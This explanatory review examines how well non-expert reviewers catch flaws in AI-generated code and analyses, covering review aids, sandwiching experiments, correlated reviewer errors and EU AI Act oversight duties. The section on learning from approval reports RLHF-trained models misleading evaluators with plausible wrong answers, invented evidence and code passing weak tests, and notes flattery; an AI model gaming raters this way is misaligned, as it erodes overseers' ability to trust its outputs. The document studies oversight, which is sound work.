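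The same researchers ran a smaller lab study of 21 students, scoring security from 0 to 7. The average score was 0 for students with no special instruction, 2.4 for those told to use AI, and 3.7 for those told to use AI and store passwords securely. Each of these groups had only five people. Some of the gain may have come from the AI, since a student who pastes the security instruction into a prompt can get safer code without knowing why it is safer.

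Distrusting AI also rarely led these students to check all of its code. Fourteen of the 21 said they did not trust AI suggestions about security, but only two students in the whole study checked every piece before using it.

### Coding without AI, and familiarity with it

In "vibe coding", people build software by prompting an AI system and running the result, reading little of the code. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who do this, split equally among non-developers, novices and professional developers. All three groups held similar views of the code and agreed that it can look right while hiding deeper problems.

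The groups differed more in what they did about it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to prompt again after an error instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

The researchers then used a regression to compare the effects of group membership and coding habits. People who spent more time coding without AI checked AI code more often and relied less on re-prompting. Once the researchers accounted for such habits, knowing whether someone was a professional or a non-developer added no predictive power.

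This is suggestive, but coding habits and group labels overlap heavily. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals coded without it for 11 or more hours a week. The labels were also unreliable. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match across two surveys a month apart, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time. Errors like these make a label look less important than it is. The survey also relies on self-reports of how often people check, so it doesn't measure how many flaws they find.

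There is even less evidence that familiarity with AI tools protects against overconfidence. People who had been vibe coding for longer relied less on prompting again, but longer use was not associated with more checking in the regression. In the study of logic problems with ChatGPT, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject helps. When the AI's suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The experienced group were experts in the judgement that the AI got wrong, whereas a programmer with 20 years' experience may never have worked with encryption.

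### Whether working with AI teaches people to review it

If coding without AI builds the ability to check code, people who learn with an AI assistant may become weaker reviewers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested part of this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

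The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without AI (p = 0.01). Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also reports a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. Either gap is large. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user would have done worse than about three quarters of the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster.

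The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and the smallest was on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned by fixing them. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. If the result holds up, AI help most harms people's debugging, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

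People used the assistant in very different ways, and their scores differed too:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
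| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as people without AI. Those who kept asking it to find and fix problems, which is what a non-expert reviewer is most likely to do, scored lowest. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understood programming well may have been more inclined to ask about concepts, and would probably have done better on the quiz anyway.

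The participants had some sense of the loss, since the group without AI reported learning more. Anthropic describes the difference in quiz scores as nearly two letter grades. The quiz came immediately after the tasks and covered one library, so it doesn't show what people would remember a month later. The participants also didn't have to review flawed AI code. The experiment shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less about the code they produced, which gives them less to draw on when they review similar code.

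### Warning people about AI code

Review aids are meant to help reviewers make better decisions without deciding for them. The simplest is a warning, which should lead people to examine work they would otherwise have accepted.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) hired 76 freelance developers to write password storage. In three of the four conditions, an imitation of ChatGPT suggested MD5, a fast, outdated hash function unsuitable for passwords. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions, and published password guidelines. All three improved security awareness, but 32% of the developers who were warned about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak implementation, mistakenly believing it was secure. Many were confident in their choice.

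A warning takes a few seconds to read, but the checking it calls for takes much longer. A warning that appears on every answer also doesn't help the reviewer choose which answers to check, and people may learn to ignore it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately.

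However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A company's staff might therefore turn the feature off, and those who need it most might do so first.

The method is also hard to apply to work the reviewer couldn't do alone. A shop owner can't write a sign-in page before looking at the AI's version. They could write down who should be able to see each page, then test whether the program enforces it, but this test would still miss any requirement they don't know about.

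Explanations are a less demanding alternative, but they help only if checking them is easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. This may be why separate steps seemed to help marketers notice the single price, while a list of technical alternatives did not.

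### Highlighting uncertain code and hedging answers

Highlighting shows reviewers which parts to read most closely. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-generated code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked code that the model had assigned a low probability, and the other marked code that a separate model predicted a programmer would change.

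Highlighting the code that people were likely to change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits. Highlighting low-probability code was no better than no highlighting. A model may assign a low probability to the variable name `total` because `amount` would work just as well, yet assign a high probability to a line that contains a serious mistake.

The useful version needs a second model, trained on how people edit code, so it may miss flaws that programmers rarely fix. Neither version can highlight missing code, so neither would have flagged the hostname check that all 44 Java developers left out. A reviewer might have assumed that the code was safe because the lines around the gap were unmarked.

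Hedged wording has a similar effect when it applies to a whole answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

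Hedging helps only if the model hedges more when it is likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, the wording carries no information, and people may reject good answers or stop noticing the hedges.

Showing several answers to the same question can also reveal uncertainty. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which seeing inconsistent answers reduced overreliance and improved understanding. But this gives the reader more text to read, and answers can agree because they all contain the same mistake.

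### Feedback on earlier mistakes

People who find out how often they were wrong can adjust their confidence, and feedback on particular mistakes can also teach them what to look for. The Bifröst system sent each student a report identifying the vulnerable parts of their code and explaining the causes. Among the 21 students whose answers Park and colleagues could match before and after, the number who distrusted the security of AI code rose from 10 to 15, and the number who gave no specific security reason for their view fell from 8 to 3.

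The students also learned from the report that the researchers had rigged the assistant, which is a good reason to trust it less. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.033 in a test that counted only shifts towards distrust. A test that counted shifts in either direction would give about 0.07. Above all, the students did no further programming tasks, so we don't know whether they would have caught the next flaw.

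*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that feedback designed to make people reflect on their own thinking reduced how much work they handed to an AI assistant. But the study's groups did not differ detectably in how well they predicted their own test scores, so it is unclear whether relying less on AI gave people a better sense of their own ability.

Accuracy feedback also requires someone who knows the right answers. A company could plant flaws in some of the changes its staff review and tell them afterwards which flaws they missed, but experts would have to prepare the flaws and keep them out of the real product.

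### Better detection or less trust

An aid can lower the miss rate without making anyone better at telling flawed work from sound work. Suppose one aid makes the invented reviewer of 100 programs suspicious of everything, while another helps them recognise flaws:

| | Flawed programs accepted | Sound programs accepted | Flawed share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 40% |
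| More suspicion | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 40% |
| Better detection | 10 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 18% |

Suspicion cuts the miss rate from 75% to 50%, which would look like a success in an experiment that used only flawed programs. But it also makes the reviewer reject 15 more sound programs, and an accepted program is as likely to be flawed as before.

By this standard, first-person hedging has the best support among these aids, because it made people's answers more accurate overall instead of only making them agree with the AI less. Highlighting likely edits also seems to direct attention to the right places, but the evidence comes from 30 programmers and doesn't show that they found more vulnerabilities. People who answer before seeing the AI's answer accept fewer wrong answers, but that alone doesn't show how many right answers they reject.

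The Bifröst report made students trust AI code less, but there is no evidence yet that it made them better at finding flaws. General warnings probably have the same limitation, because they apply equally to sound and flawed code. An instruction to store passwords securely led to safer programs, perhaps because it named a requirement that people could act on or pass to the AI. Someone who knows the requirement has to write that instruction, but someone else can review the code. Automated checkers and AI critics can also supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks.

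## What this implies for relying on non-expert overseers

An overseer is a reviewer whose approval an organisation treats as a safeguard on an AI system. One argument against giving this job to non-experts is that approval protects people only if the overseer catches flaws, and non-experts miss many serious ones. They also can't tell which flaws they have missed, so they approve the work instead of asking someone who knows more. If all of this is true, their approval adds little protection and may do harm by making others think the work has been properly checked.

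### How many flaws get through

Approval also makes one person responsible, and knowing this may make them more careful. But being responsible doesn't enable someone to spot a missing ownership check, so the protection depends mostly on how often the overseer rejects flawed work and accepts sound work.

Let *p* be the share of work that is flawed, *d* the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects (the detection rate), and *f* the false alarm rate. The flawed share of accepted work is then:

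*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the flawed work the reviewer accepts, and the denominator is all the work the reviewer accepts. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to 1,000 programs and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed programs accepted | Sound programs accepted | Flawed share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
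| 10% are flawed, reviewer catches 50% | 50 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 5.8% |
| 10% are flawed, reviewer catches 90% | 10 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 1.2% |
| 50% are flawed, reviewer catches 50% | 250 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 36% |

A reviewer who catches half of the flaws cuts the flawed share from 10% to 5.8%. But if they believe they catch 90%, they expect it to be only 1.2%.

The bottom row could describe a task outside the frontier, like the brand case that GPT-4 got wrong at BCG. The reviewer has no warning that *p* has risen from 10% to 50%, so they still expect 1.2% of the accepted programs to be flawed, when the true figure is 36%.

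### How much non-experts miss

The 50% detection rate is a guess, because few experiments have measured one for non-experts on realistic work. But there is strong evidence that they miss a lot. None of the 44 Java developers added the hostname check, and the marketers who judged the television analyses didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, even though the researchers had warned them to expect mistakes.

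Even clever people with plenty of time can fail without the right knowledge. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed this with *GPQA*, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34%, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

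The researchers rewarded question writers for writing questions that the non-experts got wrong, so the 34% doesn't apply to ordinary work. Answering a question is also different from judging someone else's answer. But the result shows that an intelligent overseer can't always look up what they don't know. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored higher than experts on a subset of these questions, so a non-expert who checks a recent model's answers to them is checking a system that usually does better than a specialist.

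### Sandwiching: non-experts with a model's help

The model itself might supply the knowledge that non-expert overseers lack. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to test this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone overseeing a model that knows more than they do, except that the experts can check how well they did.

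*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version tried at Anthropic. One group answered 100 exam questions on specialised subjects. Another answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each. Participants could question a chatbot that often made mistakes. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, whose scores in the table are published estimates.

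| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Votes of four people with the model, combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided, though they did not match the experts. This is the best evidence here that non-experts can oversee a more knowledgeable system. Unlike most overseers, however, they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. The results also cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one exceptionally strong participant from each group.

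Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Each person got four questions, and the chatbot's initial answer was right on exactly three of them. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer.

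Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the exam questions. People who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about a question were less likely to get it right. This suggests that some of them succeeded by answering when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting what the chatbot said. That works while people know things the model doesn't, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it doesn't require any skill in spotting the model's mistakes. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.)

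Sandwiching has since been applied to software. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a test in which someone without enough development expertise steers a model towards what they want, and an expert judges how well the final document matches it.

### Whether non-experts know when to ask for help

Missing many flaws would matter less if overseers knew which cases they were likely to get wrong, because they could send those to an expert. The exam questions allow a rough test of this rule. The four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. If the group had sent the other 16 questions to an expert who always answered correctly, the expert would have fixed only about 6 of the group's 22 mistakes.

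Bowman and colleagues combined the votes by multiplying confidence ratings. This makes people look more certain than they were, because multiplying exaggerates certainty when people make the same mistakes. Individually, people were 54% confident on average and 57% accurate without the model, and 80% confident and 75% accurate with it, so using the model turned slight underconfidence into slight overconfidence. On the story questions, people with the model were 75% confident and 77% accurate, so their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy.

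People also have some sense of when a model is wrong. In the experiment with law and Lojban questions, talking to the chatbot multiplied people's odds on its initial answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Many of the times people overruled a wrong answer, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself. But on average people still moved towards the wrong answers, and a model that makes mistakes consistently would give them no contradictions to find.

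Checking other sources doesn't necessarily help. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, the freelancers were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Someone who confirms five true statements in an answer may feel that they have checked all of it, even if a sixth statement is false.

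Non-experts have some sense of what they are missing, but their confidence is not reliable enough for deciding which work an expert should see. Some also approve work despite their doubts, as Sonar's survey suggested many developers do.

### Why a second reviewer may not help

Adding a second non-expert reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different flaws. If each misses half of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only a quarter. But if half of the flaws are visible to anyone who runs the program and the rest require security knowledge that neither reviewer has, both catch the same flaws and together they still miss half.

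The second reviewer can even make things slightly worse. In the example with 100 flawed and 900 sound programs, suppose the two reviewers miss the same flaws but wrongly reject different sound programs, and a program needs both approvals:

| | Flawed programs accepted | Sound programs accepted | Flawed share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated misses | 25 | 729 | 3.3% |
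| Two reviewers, the same misses | 50 | 729 | 6.4% |

If the second reviewer misses the same flawed programs as the first, the second review removes 81 sound programs and no flawed ones. Most managers would still be reassured that two people had approved the programs that remain.

Reviewers miss the same errors often enough to matter. No group of the 44 Java developers, however large, would have noticed the missing hostname check. The overlap in reviewers' mistakes can be estimated from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which students with Python experience judged whether AI-written programs were correct. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation between different students' verdicts was 0.63, while the correlation between their verdicts and the truth was only 0.49. If the students' mistakes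 had been unrelated, their verdicts would have matched only because both tracked the truth, and the correlation between them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher figure suggests that they often misjudged the same programs.

Using the same AI system can make reviewers' mistakes more alike. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, combining four people's votes raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points when they worked alone but only 2.6 points when they all used the chatbot. On the story questions, the gain was larger with the chatbot (9.2 points) than alone (1.4 points), perhaps because people asked it about different parts of the story. Each group had only four people, so neither result is conclusive.

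A second reviewer's knowledge matters more than the number of reviewers. A marketer and a statistician would probably miss different flaws in an analysis. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops a related idea for tasks beyond any single expert. Specialists who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and researchers can combine these partial judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy. The estimate describes overall performance, so it doesn't show whether a particular program should be approved.

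### When models learn from people's approval

Human approval also shapes the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters reward whatever convinces them, the model can raise its score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

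Wen and colleagues looked for the latter with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from a chatbot comparison website. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study tended to write a few simple tests of their own.

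People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run tests. The table shows how often they approved answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
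|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than choosing between the two options at random.

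The trained models' wrong answers contained more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that a student evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

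However, the experiment had problems that probably inflated the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. This made it almost impossible for the model to be right, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a right answer because it wasn't given the story at all. The model could therefore only learn to sound plausible. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

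Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general reward, a newer model and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper doesn't mention this, and that a developer would normally treat such limits as bugs.

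The criticism doesn't affect the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The faulty setup is still relevant to non-expert oversight, because a reward model that never saw the story resembles a rater who can't judge whether the code is secure. Training on either one's approval rewards plausibility rather than correctness, unless the right answer also looks better.

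Other evidence also suggests that models learn to please raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers that received the top rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%, and misleading language became more common. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's rating data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. It adds that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Flattery is easier to notice than a missing security check, so raters may keep overlooking problems in technical work for longer.

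### What non-experts can judge

Much of the evidence against non-experts comes from tasks that researchers chose because the flaws were technical and hard to see. On other matters, non-experts may be the best judges. A shop owner knows which customers should get a discount, and a patient knows whether a treatment plan ignores something they care about. An expert could confirm that the shop's program runs securely but not notice that it gives discounts to the wrong customers. People can also report harm to themselves without understanding its cause. For example, someone whose loan application fails because of a wrong address can object without reading the code.

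Experts aren't a perfect alternative. The GPQA experts got about a third of the questions in their own fields wrong, and even very experienced radiologists usually followed wrong suggestions. An organisation may gain very little by replacing a non-expert with a tired expert who has 40 other changes to approve.

More human control does not always lead to better decisions either. Recchia and colleagues summarise Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about putting a non-expert in charge of a system that is usually right.

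People and AI can work well together if each handles the cases that suit them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking AI answers, found that using the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ones gave better results than relying on either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but showing them its explanation, confidence and verdict led to overreliance. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

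AI help often makes work better on average, even when nobody catches the remaining flaws. The consultants who designed a shoe with GPT-4 did better work, and the developers who used Gemini were less likely to store passwords insecurely. These gains are a reason to use AI, but they would remain even if the non-expert's final approval did nothing.

Most of the experiments also used older models and gave people an hour or two, with no colleagues to ask and no automated tests. In a company that has newer models, colleagues and tests, any protection would come from the whole process. The company would still be wrong to count a non-expert's approval as a security check, but the rest of the process might be enough without it.

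### When non-expert approval is enough

In the example where 5.8% of accepted programs were flawed, the reviewer accepted 810 sound programs and 50 flawed ones, or about 16 sound programs for each flawed one. Accepting the whole batch is therefore better than rejecting it if each flawed program does less than 16 times as much harm as a sound one does good. The overconfident reviewer, who expects 810 sound programs and only 10 flawed ones, would accept the batch even if each flawed program did 80 times as much harm as a sound one does good. On the task outside the frontier, the ratio of sound to flawed work is only 1.8 to 1.

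A flaw costs less when the reviewer will notice the failure soon and can undo it, so these are useful things to ask about any piece of AI work:

| Work | Would the reviewer notice a failure? | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chart of figures they know well | Usually | Yes, before showing it to anyone |
| A script that sorts copies of files | Yes | Yes, the originals are safe |
| A script that deletes duplicates from the only copy | Perhaps weeks later | No |
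| A price based on a sales model | Slowly, if at all | Only for future sales |
| A sign-in page for customers | Probably not before an attack | Not once someone has stolen the passwords |

A non-expert can reasonably approve the chart and the sorting script, because they can compare the result with what they wanted and a mistake wastes only a few minutes. The same person can make the deletion script much safer without reading it, by running it on a backup first. This limits the damage a flaw can do, which is often easier than learning to detect one.

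Trying out the sign-in page can't replace knowledge of how people attack such pages. The owner can approve the layout and wording, but someone with security knowledge should approve how the page handles passwords, or the owner should use an established sign-in service. For the sales model, a trial is more useful but still not a complete check. A company could try the new price in one region for a month before adopting it everywhere, which would make a bad recommendation easier to notice and reverse.

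The risk of relying on a non-expert reviewer can depend on scale. A mistake that takes five minutes to fix is harmless in one spreadsheet but not in a tool that 10,000 people use, and an AI agent that acts every few seconds can take many actions before anyone checks them. For a non-expert, approving a single output is therefore a very different decision from giving an agent permission to keep working.

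### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Most ordinary coding assistants and spreadsheet tools fall outside this category, so the rules wouldn't cover the shop owner's sign-in page.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

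Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. That wording appears to exclude an overseer who can't judge the work at all. But neither article specifies how to test competence or what share of errors an overseer should catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

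The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, and many developers accepted weak password storage despite a warning. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the reliability of an AI agent and its human overseers together, cautions that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

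Competence in the subject may not be enough, either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports workshops in which people who knew the subject had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Some groups later proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with unusual answers or no points. A non-expert could do neither, because both take knowledge of the subject. Regrading every test also saves no work, so a school that adopted the system to save time would have a reason to discourage this most thorough form of oversight.
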